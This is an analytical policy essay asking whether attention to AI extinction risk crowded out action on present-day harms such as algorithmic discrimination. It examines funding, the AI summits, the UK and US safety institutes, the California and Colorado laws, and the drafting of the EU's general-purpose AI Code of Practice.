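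Separate donors can still compete for the same people. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising safety projects than people to work on them, and it encourages the organisations it funds to pay more to attract top talent. A computer scientist who might have joined DAIR may find that a safety group pays much more. Such a hire would displace work on present-day harms even if Ford and MacArthur never cut a grant, and it would not show up in figures on philanthropic spending.

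A planned Anthropic fund could soon be far larger than all these sums. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth $100 billion if the company reached a value of $2 trillion. Anthropic intends to keep most of its safety research inside the company and has named the effects of AI on jobs as one possible use of the fund. A company whose founders are known for worrying about catastrophe might therefore become the biggest donor on a present-day harm. But Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving, so the fund could support workers who lose their jobs to AI but could not pay for a campaign for a law that made Anthropic liable for the losses.

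### What a switch would look like

Totals can't show whether anyone moved money or staff from one subject to the other. Better evidence would be a foundation that closed a programme on algorithmic discrimination and opened one on catastrophic risk, preferably with a memo giving the reason. A newspaper that moved a reporter from facial recognition to superintelligence would also count, as would a group that lost its funding and learned that the money had gone to AI safety. The foundation example would be stronger if the rest of the budget had not changed, since a foundation making cuts everywhere might have closed the programme anyway.

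The two foundations that Grunewald examined have not made such a switch. The MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* still calls evaluation, auditing and accountability essential to governing AI. In May 2025 Ford approved $100,000 for the Partnership on AI to work on auditing, disclosure and standards. A year later both foundations helped fund the Humanity AI grants to DAIR and AI Now. This evidence extends to three years after the extinction statement and is better than what Grunewald had, but both foundations have long been committed to this work and were perhaps the least likely to abandon it.

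The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit with ties to the AI safety movement, has pledged $10 million by the end of 2027 for coverage of AI in mainstream and independent outlets, according to *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026). Humanity AI's first round of grants included $500,000 to the Pulitzer Center for reporting on AI. Tarbell's money is new, so it doesn't have to reduce coverage of present-day harms. But if a newspaper uses it to pay its only AI reporter to cover catastrophic risk for a year, the paper will probably have to delay stories about harms such as wrongful arrests.

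## What governments did: summits, safety institutes and laws

Critics care about headlines and grants mainly because these may influence what governments do. If the distraction hypothesis holds for governments, those that put existential risk on their agendas should have adopted fewer or weaker accountability measures than they otherwise would have. If there was positive spillover instead, they should have adopted more measures or stronger ones.

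Existential risk has become a lower priority on several official agendas since 2024, which allows a further check. If it had been drawing attention away from present-day harms, those harms should have received more attention as it declined. If the two concerns support each other, they should have declined together.

### Bletchley Park

The UK government's summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 is the critics' best example of an agenda tilted towards existential risk. Four of the first day's roundtables were about risks, according to the chairs' summaries in the government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). One dealt with people misusing AI to attack computer networks or design weapons, one with sudden leaps in AI's abilities, and one with humans losing control of it. Only the fourth, on AI's effects on society, was mainly about subjects such as elections, crime and inequality.

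The discussions were less one-sided than the timetable. Participants in the session on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk but could not rule it out for future ones. Those in the session on society called AI's risks an "existential threat" to democracy, civil rights and fairness. They wanted governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy and liability apply to AI, and to test systems in the settings where people use them.

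The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, explained in advance why the summit would focus on misuse and loss of control. It said that bias, misinformation and mass automation were "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country's own. The international processes included work at the OECD and the Council of Europe, and the organisers wanted a small meeting of around 100 people that would not duplicate it. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the same reason for the narrow scope but still judges the summit a substantive contribution.

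More than 100 organisations and experts disagreed, among them Amnesty International, the AI Now Institute and several international trade union federations. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes their open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They complained that the summit focused on remote dangers from systems whose makers wanted to shape the rules, while algorithms were already being used to fire people and profile loan applicants by postcode. They also argued that dealing with such problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", a claim that work on present-day harms also helps with existential risk.

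Some critics doubted the organisers' promise that the government would deal with bias at home. Amnesty International's *Artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023) points out that Sunak had just promoted AI as a way to "clamp down on benefit fraudsters". The Open Rights Group, which helped to organise the letter, said that automated decisions by public bodies were already exposing citizens to error and bias on a massive scale.

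*Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) attributes the tilt partly to the influence of American technology companies. It argues that their involvement helps because rules are unlikely to work without their cooperation, but that it also makes it harder to get governments to engage seriously with misinformation, copyright and threats to elections.

The Bletchley summit shows that existential risk can dominate a meeting. It had only two days and about 100 places, so the sessions on existential risk left less room for other subjects. It is weaker evidence that this focus prevented any rules on present-day harms. In March 2023, two months before the extinction statement, the British government had published a white paper on AI regulation in which it chose to have existing regulators apply broad principles, without new legislation at first. The summit could hardly have displaced a law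 on bias, since ministers were not planning to pass one.

The summit also gave politicians an occasion to talk about present-day harms. Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, spoke in London the day before she joined it. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she accepted that AI-designed bioweapons could endanger humanity. She then asked whether the threat was not also existential for a pensioner who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, or a young father who goes to prison because of biased facial recognition. She argued that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". Harris would probably have spoken about AI that week anyway, since President Biden had just signed an executive order on it. But she used the language of existential risk to press older concerns before an audience that had come to London to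 discuss that risk, which could be an example of positive spillover.

### From safety to adoption

Later hosts gave the summits different themes.

| Summit | Main themes | Present-day harms |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | One of four roundtables on risk |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Little in the companies' commitments, which were about the most advanced models |
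| Paris, February 2025 | Public goods, work, culture, security and governance | A workstream on the labour market |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Adoption and economic development | Job losses and electricity demand largely unaddressed |

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) reports that at Seoul, companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu AI voluntarily committed to keep the risks of their most advanced systems at tolerable levels. This was the summit's most concrete result, and it did not address discrimination, although the declaration's mention of "inclusivity" might have made room for it. Critics could reasonably say that the declaration only mentioned fairness, while companies made commitments on catastrophic risk.

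The French hosts of the next summit, in Paris, widened the agenda. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists five workstreams for the summit, one on the labour market and only one on trust, safety and security. If concern about existential risk had been keeping present-day harms off the agenda, this summit was a good opportunity to raise them.

JD Vance, the new American vice president, told the meeting that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, as Shivaram (2025) reports in *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*. *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), by the American law firm Mintz, lists his four priorities. They included avoiding excessive regulation and removing "ideological bias" from AI, but also finding a path to growth that favoured workers.

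Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the Paris declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and references to inclusivity and diversity. A British spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity and did too little on national security.

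Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes how adoption and development had replaced safety as the organising idea by the New Delhi summit. Sinha (2026), in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to Be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, sees this as the logical conclusion of a shift from regulation to innovation that had begun in Paris. Present-day harms did not become the focus instead. Mahapatra (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit*, found that officials and technology leaders debated access to key models but did not address potential job losses or rising electricity demand. According to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), the 89 signatories of the final declaration, including the United States and China, dropped the word "inclusivity", and the organisers renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons".

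In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) observe that people from both AI ethics and AI safety had moved to events outside the official programme. The organisers in New Delhi recorded 600,000 participants but kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the chief executives attended. Alanoca and Okolo also think that sessions on societal impact were never central, even in 2023.

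The decline in attention to existential risk therefore did little to advance action on present-day harms, apart from the workstream in Paris. This counts against the idea that concern about existential risk was the main obstacle to such action. It doesn't show that the two concerns help each other, because governments may have neglected both in their enthusiasm for investment.

The next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that the Swiss hosts want to stress participation by all countries, including developing ones. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister who announced the dates, named arbitrary surveillance and disinformation among the threats that governments should recognise. He was speaking for a coalition of about 40 countries, so his list may not reflect the summit's agenda.

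### The two safety institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. The British institute would test advanced models for risks including bias and misinformation, according to GovInsider's *The UK’s AI Safety Summit*. In February 2025, three days after Vance's speech, the British government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on crime and on the most serious risks, such as AI helping people make chemical and biological weapons.

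This is the closest example in the public record to what critics feared. A body with limited staff stopped working on bias but continued to work on catastrophic risks, including how people might lose control of AI. But it also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, including fraud and the production of child abuse images, so work on some present-day harms gained from the change. The government was prioritizing security over fairness, rather than distant dangers over current ones.

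Another possible explanation is political timing. Ministers mentioned bias together with freedom of speech, over which the new American administration had been attacking European governments. Britain had also just joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration. Ministers may have wanted to please Washington, or they may have thought equality and data protection regulators were better placed to deal with bias. Showing that concern about existential risk displaced work on fairness would require evidence such as a plan that moved researchers from testing for bias to testing for loss of control.

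The American institute changed more thoroughly. In March 2025 Wired reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the institute's parent agency, had sent new instructions to outside scientists working with the institute. The agency had removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the instructions, and asked the scientists to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June the Department of Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept the job of testing models for dangers to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

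In both countries, some work on catastrophic risk survived by becoming a matter of national security, while officials came to treat fairness as a partisan cause. The order of events doesn't fit a simple account in which concern about extinction displaced concern about fairness. Talk of extinction most influenced governments in 2023 and 2024, when both institutes were new and still talked about fairness. Fairness lost its place in 2025, as both institutes dropped "safety" from their names. In the United States, a change of political priorities plainly set back work on both concerns, though fairness suffered more. Britain is harder to judge because Labour, which replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, had neither founded the institute nor set its original remit.

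### The Biden order and its repeal

Biden signed his executive order on 30 October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. It required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. It also directed agencies to act against discrimination by algorithms, for example in housing and public benefits. In her London speech, Harris mentioned two further measures: a programme for reporting unsafe AI in hospitals and tools to help people recognise AI-generated content. Buolamwini, who had warned that month about lawmakers' attention being diverted, called the order "quite comprehensive".

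The order counts against the prediction that a government alarmed by extinction would neglect bias, but it is only modest evidence that concern about extinction helps action on bias. The Biden administration had already published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which dealt with algorithmic discrimination, in 2022, and Harris described the order as building on it. Some provisions on bias would probably have appeared without any talk of extinction.

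A critic could also argue that the provisions on powerful models had more force than those on discrimination. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law meant for national emergencies, to require private companies to report on powerful models. Most of the provisions on discrimination directed agencies to write guidance or use existing powers. But there was a legal reason for this difference, since a president can instruct federal agencies much more freely than private employers.

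Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) note in *Regulating AI* that his administration described such policies as barriers to innovation. Because Biden had addressed both kinds of risk in one order, the measures on each benefited from support for the other, but Trump could also cancel them all at once.

### California and Colorado

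California's legislature considered both kinds of risk in 2024. Its bill on catastrophic risk, SB 1047, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and they would have faced legal action if a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill attracted national attention for months before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

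In the same month Newsom signed bills against deepfakes in elections, sexually explicit deepfakes, and unauthorised digital copies of performers. His office said he had signed 17 bills on generative AI within 30 days. SB 1047 may have used some of the legislature's capacity to deal with AI, but the legislature still had enough left to pass these other bills.

Deepfakes are easy to legislate on, however, because almost nobody defends them. A better test is AB 2930, a bill against discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring. Legislators narrowed it to cover only employment, and its author shelved it on the last night of the session. It was the bill closest to what critics of the focus on existential risk wanted, and it failed in the same session in which SB 1047 was the most famous AI bill in the country. Business groups had also opposed AB 2930, so it might have failed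 even without SB 1047.

In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two of California's election deepfake laws, one because it conflicted with federal protection for online platforms and the other because it restricted free speech. In September the state adopted SB 53, a narrower law on catastrophic risk. California thus gained a law on catastrophic risk and lost some of its rules on a present-day harm, but the reasons for that loss had nothing to do with existential risk.

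Colorado went further on discrimination than any other state. A law that Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024 required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important matters. Employers and lenders would have had to assess their systems' effects and tell people when AI had helped to decide against them. Polis had reservations from the start and asked legislators to revise the law before it took effect.

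Colorado legislators postponed the state's AI Act from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law keeps duties to notify people and explain decisions, but drops the general duty to prevent discrimination. Opponents of the original law had objected mainly to its costs to business and its unclear terms. Migineishvili and colleagues report that the state's own AI task force had asked for a better definition of the "consequential decisions" that the law covered.

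Critics say that concern about existential risk crowds out accountability measures, and Colorado's AI law was the leading American attempt at such a measure. It passed a year after the extinction statement, and legislators weakened it in a debate that was hardly about extinction. The case suggests that accountability measures have more direct opponents than the people who warn about extinction.

### The attempts to override state laws

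In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The House passed it in May as part of a budget bill, and the Senate's version would have withheld federal money from states that regulated AI. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

Opposition to the moratorium was unusually broad, including 40 state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors, civil rights groups, trade unions and online child-safety organisations. Groups worried about catastrophic risk also opposed it, and Amodei criticised it in the New York Times. The opponents were defending different laws. A civil rights group wanted to save Colorado's rules on discrimination, while a safety group wanted states to remain free to regulate the most powerful models. The moratorium threatened both, so each had a reason to help the other.

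This is the best example so far of the alliance that Tegmark recommended in 2023. It also fits Narayanan's view that political coalitions did not suffer the damage he once expected. But 99 senators voted against the moratorium, which makes it hard to credit any one group. It would probably have failed without the people who worry about extinction. Many Republicans objected simply because they did not want the federal government to overrule their states.

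Supporters of an override tried again later that year but failed to add one to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His executive order singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to replace many state laws with a national framework.

### What officials worry about

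Officials' views may show an effect of the extinction warnings earlier than laws do. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected local officials in the spring of 2022 and another 504 in May and June 2023, when the warnings were at their height.

Between the two surveys, the share of officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Much of the change came from Republicans, whose agreement rose from 43% to 68%. But support for specific policies did not change significantly, and neither did what officials expected AI to do. Across both years, 52% supported bias audits of AI used in hiring, and more officials opposed a ban on police use of facial recognition than supported one.

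This repeats the pattern in the experiments, where alarming messages raised general demand for regulation more clearly than support for particular rules. The survey could easily have missed a moderate change, however. Each official answered only five of the 15 policy questions, so about 175 people in the first year and 168 in the second rated bias audits. The standard error of the difference between the two years is roughly

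√(0.52 × 0.48 × (1/175 + 1/168)) ≈ 0.054

A change of less than about ten points could therefore be due to chance. The results are good evidence against a collapse in support for bias audits, but not against a fall of five points. ChatGPT also came out between the surveys, and Hatz and colleagues think this is a likely reason that support for regulation increased.

Migineishvili and colleagues read the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one, and compared the risks mentioned with those in a database of 65 research documents about AI risk. Almost all the reports came out in 2023 or later.

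| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 40% | 44% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 48% | 0% |

Discrimination appeared in 11 of the 18 reports. No committee mentioned the risk illustrated by the paperclip story, that an AI could cause disaster by pursuing a seemingly harmless goal. The reports contain almost no discussion of extinction, which suggests that the subject had not taken over official thinking.

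The committees did little about discrimination, though. The study counted any mention of a risk, however brief, and found that the reports generally discussed benefits in more depth. The committees' recommendations were often vague, and several were only for more study or another committee. On biased algorithms, the committees tended to call for risk assessments without asking why policing or housing was unequal.

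Migineishvili and colleagues suggest a reason unrelated to superintelligence: eleven committees wanted to promote economic growth, and many heard more from industry than from community groups. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from industry and only three from civic groups. The open letter to Sunak contained a similar complaint about who was included. Industry's presence coincided with a focus on existential risk at Bletchley but not in New Jersey. Critics who want better rules on bias may therefore gain more by changing who is consulted than by shifting attention away from existential risk.

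State reports aren't evidence about national governments, where existential risk has had more influence. State committees may also have left catastrophic risks to the federal government for the same reason that the Bletchley summit's organisers left bias to other forums.

### Why no case isolates the effect

ChatGPT came out a few months before the warnings of 2023 and drew legislators' attention to every kind of AI risk. Hatz and colleagues cite a rise in AI bills in Congress from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. If a government then acted on both extinction risk and deepfakes, the popularity of chatbots could explain both. Later, elections brought in governments with different priorities, and companies lobbied against rules for both kinds of risk.

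The warnings also reached every government at about the same time, so no country can show what would have happened without them. Researchers could instead compare places where existential risk rose far up the agenda with places where it did not:

effect = (change in accountability measures where it rose) − (change where it did not)

Suppose a state that spent a session on a catastrophic risk bill went from two accountability laws a year to five, while a similar state without such a bill went from two to four. The estimated effect would be (5 − 2) − (4 − 2) = +1 law a year. This estimate is correct only if the two states would otherwise have changed by the same amount. California took up SB 1047 partly because the leading AI companies are there, and its legislators have more staff and more interest in technology than most. Those advantages would have produced extra deepfake laws even without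 the bill, so the estimate would wrongly include those laws as an effect of the debate about catastrophe.

Counting laws also treats a ban on fake campaign videos as equal to a duty to prevent discrimination in hiring. By that measure California did well in 2024, even though AB 2930, which would have created such a duty, failed. A closer study of that bill would be more useful than a longer list of laws. Legislators' calendars and correspondence might show whether its supporters lost hearings, staff time or votes to SB 1047, or whether business opposition was enough on its own to stop AB 2930.

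## Rules written for both kinds of risk

California's legislature addressed discrimination and catastrophe in separate bills in 2024, so the bills could compete for hearings and votes. A single rule can instead cover both risks, so people who fear extinction and people who campaign against biased software can support the same text, although they may disagree about what belongs in it.

### Shared tools and single-purpose tools

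Five common regulatory tools can address either kind of risk, but a rule designed to prevent catastrophe needs additions before it helps people who face discrimination.

| Tool | How it can help against catastrophe | What a rule must add to reach discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Companies tell a regulator when a model attacks a computer network or escapes control | A definition of "incident" that includes unlawful discrimination, and a way for the people affected to report it |
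| Outside audits | Independent experts test a model for dangerous abilities | Access to records of how the system treated different groups in real use |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees can reveal a danger that their company is hiding | Protection for reports of discrimination, including reports by staff of the employers and lenders that use the system |
| Liability | Companies pay for the damage their models cause | A right for individuals to sue and to obtain the evidence they need |
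| Disclosure | Companies publish their safety plans and test results | Separate results for each group, and notice to people when AI helped to decide about them |

Most of these additions are necessary because discrimination is hard to see in a single case. If a model shuts down a power grid, everyone knows that something has gone wrong. A woman whom hiring software rejects doesn't know how the software treated the men who applied. In an invented example, an employer's software shortlists 100 of 500 men and 60 of 500 equally qualified women. A bias audit compares the two rates:

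(60 ÷ 500) ÷ (100 ÷ 500) = 0.12 ÷ 0.20 = 0.6

American regulators have long treated it as a sign of possible discrimination when one sex is selected at less than 80% of the rate of the other. To check hiring software for this, an auditor needs to know each applicant's sex and whether the software shortlisted them. The employer has those records, but the company that built the underlying AI model usually doesn't. A rule that lets outside experts examine powerful models in a laboratory would therefore not be enough to detect this bias.

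Other tools mainly serve one aim. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶. These thresholds pick out the models most likely to have dangerous new abilities, but a far smaller program that ranks job applicants can still reject people by race. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon don't protect those applicants, and a bias audit of hiring software reveals little about whether a more advanced system would resist being switched off.

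A rule that covers both kinds of risk doesn't remove competition for staff. An office that receives reports of both cyberattacks and biased lending still has to decide which to investigate first, so work on one can delay work on the other.

### Four versions of the EU's code

The AI Act requires companies whose models pose systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act doesn't make clear what this means in practice. The European Commission therefore appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act.

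The experts who led the safety and security chapter included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who had signed the 2023 extinction statement. They published three drafts before the final text, so the Code is an unusually good place to look for displacement.

| Version | Risks on the main list | Position of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | On the main list |
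| Second draft, open for comment until January 2025 | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of human oversight; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | On the main list, with a narrower definition |
| Third draft, open for comment until March 2025 | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | On a list of optional risks |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | An example that companies must consider when they look for further risks |

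DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* lists the six risks in the first version. Some critics thought that even this list leaned too far towards catastrophe. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) complained that it favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over proven risks to fundamental rights. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* applied the distraction hypothesis to companies' safety teams, predicting that significant effort on some of the listed categories would probably leave risks with more recent evidence under-resourced.

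The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept discrimination on its list of risks but covered only large-scale, illegal discrimination that came from a model's own tendencies, not from deliberate misuse. One example was the widespread use of a model in high-stakes automated decisions. The draft also merged automated AI research into loss of human oversight, reducing the list from six risks to five.

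The big change came in the third draft, which put discrimination on a long list of optional risks, along with threats to privacy and the production of child sexual abuse images (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, 2025). Under the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a company had to assess such a risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Companies had to define levels of danger in advance only for the four main risks.

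### The objection and the drafters' reasons

Civil society groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the 5Rights Foundation protested in a joint letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They said the draft dropped a duty to investigate risks and let companies choose which ones to consider. They also said this would weaken the shared tools. For example, outside evaluators would examine only the risks that companies had identified, so an independent audit might never cover bias.

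In the letter, the groups list three reasons given for the change and answer each. One was to make compliance as easy as possible by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The groups replied that those frameworks were inadequate, and that Google's and Meta's left out bias and discrimination altogether. This is a good reply, because what a company already does can't show what the law requires of it.

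Another reason was that risks to rights arise more clearly when someone builds a model into a product, so the product's makers should deal with them. The groups answered that training and fine-tuning also create these risks, and that the Act expects model developers to address them regardless of others' duties. Both sides have a point. Measuring bias in hiring requires the employer's records, but if hundreds of employers use software built on the same biased model, its developer may be the only company able to fix the cause.

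The last reason was the Act's legal definition of systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Older and weaker models discriminate too, so it is hard to call bias specific to the most advanced ones. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, and CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that an explanatory passage of the Act explicitly mentions bias and discrimination. The politicians who had negotiated the Act also wrote to the Commission to object to the narrow reading. They thought a risk could also be systemic because so many people use a model, as Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues explain.

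The chairs kept to their interpretation. In their statement on the final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they call the link to the most advanced capabilities the core of the definition. They had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. Their reading is defensible, but it can't fully explain the change, because the second draft had used the same criterion to select its risks, including discrimination. The drafters must have changed their minds about how to apply the criterion, or had another reason.

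### Did catastrophic risks push discrimination out?

The drafters removed discrimination from the main list without replacing it, which cut the list from five risks to four. Loss of control had been on the list from the beginning. They also kept manipulation, which threatens democratic rights and already happens, so they did not limit the list to extinction risks.

The list of risks had no fixed length, but companies' willingness to sign was limited. The joint letter says that the chairs were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code" to attract signatures. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that a participant at a workshop in March 2025 spoke of the need to demand less of companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. If each compulsory risk made companies less willing to sign, then including some risks made it harder to include others, such as discrimination, which was left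 off the compulsory list.

Concern about catastrophe may also have influenced the Code indirectly. At the Seoul summit in 2024, leading companies promised to manage the risks of their most advanced models. If the drafters borrowed the scope of the companies' frameworks to keep the Code simple, an earlier success for people worried about catastrophe helped produce a rule that neglected bias. That would be displacement, even if nobody involved thought discrimination unimportant.

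It would still be only part of the effect. Without concern about the most advanced models, the EU might not have written special duties for them or the list from which discrimination was removed. The critics' case would be much stronger if the companies' comments on the second draft showed that they would have accepted keeping discrimination on the list in exchange for dropping loss of control. If they would have opposed including discrimination anyway, their resistance to regulation explains its removal better than fear of extinction does.

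### What the final text still does about discrimination

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) partly reversed the downgrade. Every signatory must assess the four main risks and must also look for others, in three steps:

1. The company compiles a list of possible risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Non-discrimination is one of the examples it must draw on.
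2. It analyses them, considering among other things whether each is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the European market and can spread at scale.
3. It decides which of them are systemic risks and assesses those in full.

A company could consider bias in the first step and drop it in the third, arguing that weaker models are biased too. The company must describe this process in a report to the Commission's AI Office, so the office could challenge the decision. But the public may never learn of it, because companies have to publish summaries only when necessary to deal with systemic risks.

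That decision also determines how useful most of the shared tools are. Outside experts test models for systemic risks, and the Code's whistleblower safeguards cover information about those risks. If a company has decided that bias is not a systemic risk, the Code may not help an employee who reveals it, though other laws might protect them.

Incident reporting is the exception. Companies must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, and a death within ten. They have 15 days to report a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, whether or not they had identified discrimination as a systemic risk. The report must describe the harm and the victim or group affected. So if a court found that software built on a company's model had unlawfully rejected female job applicants, the company would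 probably have to report it. But somebody has to discover the pattern first, and the Code doesn't require anyone to collect the hiring records that would reveal it.

The underlying rules applied from August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them immediately. Enforcement would begin a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

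### California's SB 53

California made a similar choice more openly in SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the law as a less strict version of SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one of the most advanced models will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

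Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit would not meet any part of this definition. The police used a facial recognition program rather than one of the most advanced general-purpose models, the arrest harmed one person, and the program did none of the things listed. Discrimination against a million job applicants would not count either, however much income they lost.

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists the law's four main duties for AI developers. Developers must publish a report before they release a new model and must report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that an earlier version of the bill set no particular standards for companies' safety plans and only required companies to explain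 what they did about catastrophic risk.

These duties offer little to people AI is harming now. The report on a new model must describe the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A rejected job applicant's lawyer might use the report to show that an employer had ignored a restriction on automated hiring. Critical safety incidents include some smaller harms, such as a loss of control that injures one person, but not discrimination or ordinary fraud.

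The whistleblower provisions are also narrow. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), they protect people who report dangers to the public from a catastrophic risk, or violations of the law itself. An engineer who found that a model gave worse medical advice to Black patients would have to rely on other laws for protection. The part of SB 53 with the broadest potential use is CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster that startups and researchers could use to study bias as well as catastrophic risk.

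Unlike the EU's code, SB 53 does not appear to have lost provisions on discrimination as it was amended. The amendments listed in a later California State Assembly analysis mostly narrowed the rules on catastrophe. For example, they limited some categories of incident to those that caused harm and excluded dangers from information that was already public in much the same form. States have tended to handle other harms in separate bills, and ZwillGen (2025) mentions bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. Separate bills avoid an argument over which harms belong on one list, but a bill on discrimination can then fail by itself, as AB 2930 did.

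### Backing the same rule for different reasons

Before the disputes of 2023, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed a way for the two camps to cooperate in *Bridging the Gap*. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. People who make such an agreement support the same practical measure without settling why it is right. Governments with very different philosophies adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way.

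The approach suits cases where people are unlikely to resolve a disagreement soon and need to act before they do. Stix and Maas thought both conditions held for AI, though they admitted others might dispute the urgency. They also assumed that experts have more influence when they appear united. They cited scientists whose agreement on concrete goals helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and nanotechnology researchers whose public quarrel in 2003 may have reduced their influence. These cases make the assumption plausible, but they are too few to show that unity increased the experts' influence.

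They suggested four areas for cooperation: norms for publishing risky research, military AI, disinformation, and protection from hidden attempts to control people's behaviour. None of these is mainly about discrimination in jobs or lending. The EU's code followed the same pattern. Manipulation, which is close to two of their areas, stayed on the main list in every version, but discrimination did not. The agreement also held for incident reporting, where one procedure covers both cyberattacks and breaches of fundamental rights.

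Agreement broke down over the meaning of "systemic risk". In the AI Act, the term worked much like an incompletely theorized agreement. Legislators worried about loss of control could point to the definition's words about advanced capabilities, those worried about discrimination could point to its words about fundamental rights, and they could all vote for it without deciding which words mattered more. The people who drafted the Code had to decide, because companies needed to know what to test for.

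Stix and Maas had warned of this danger. They wrote that an agreement that avoids the underlying dispute can prove brittle, and that one based on vague principles may only look like agreement. They advised people to agree on specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named tests. That is good advice, although it means the two sides must argue earlier. If the AI Act itself had listed the risks that companies must assess, supporters of rules against discrimination could have fought to include it before the vote, while they still had bargaining power.

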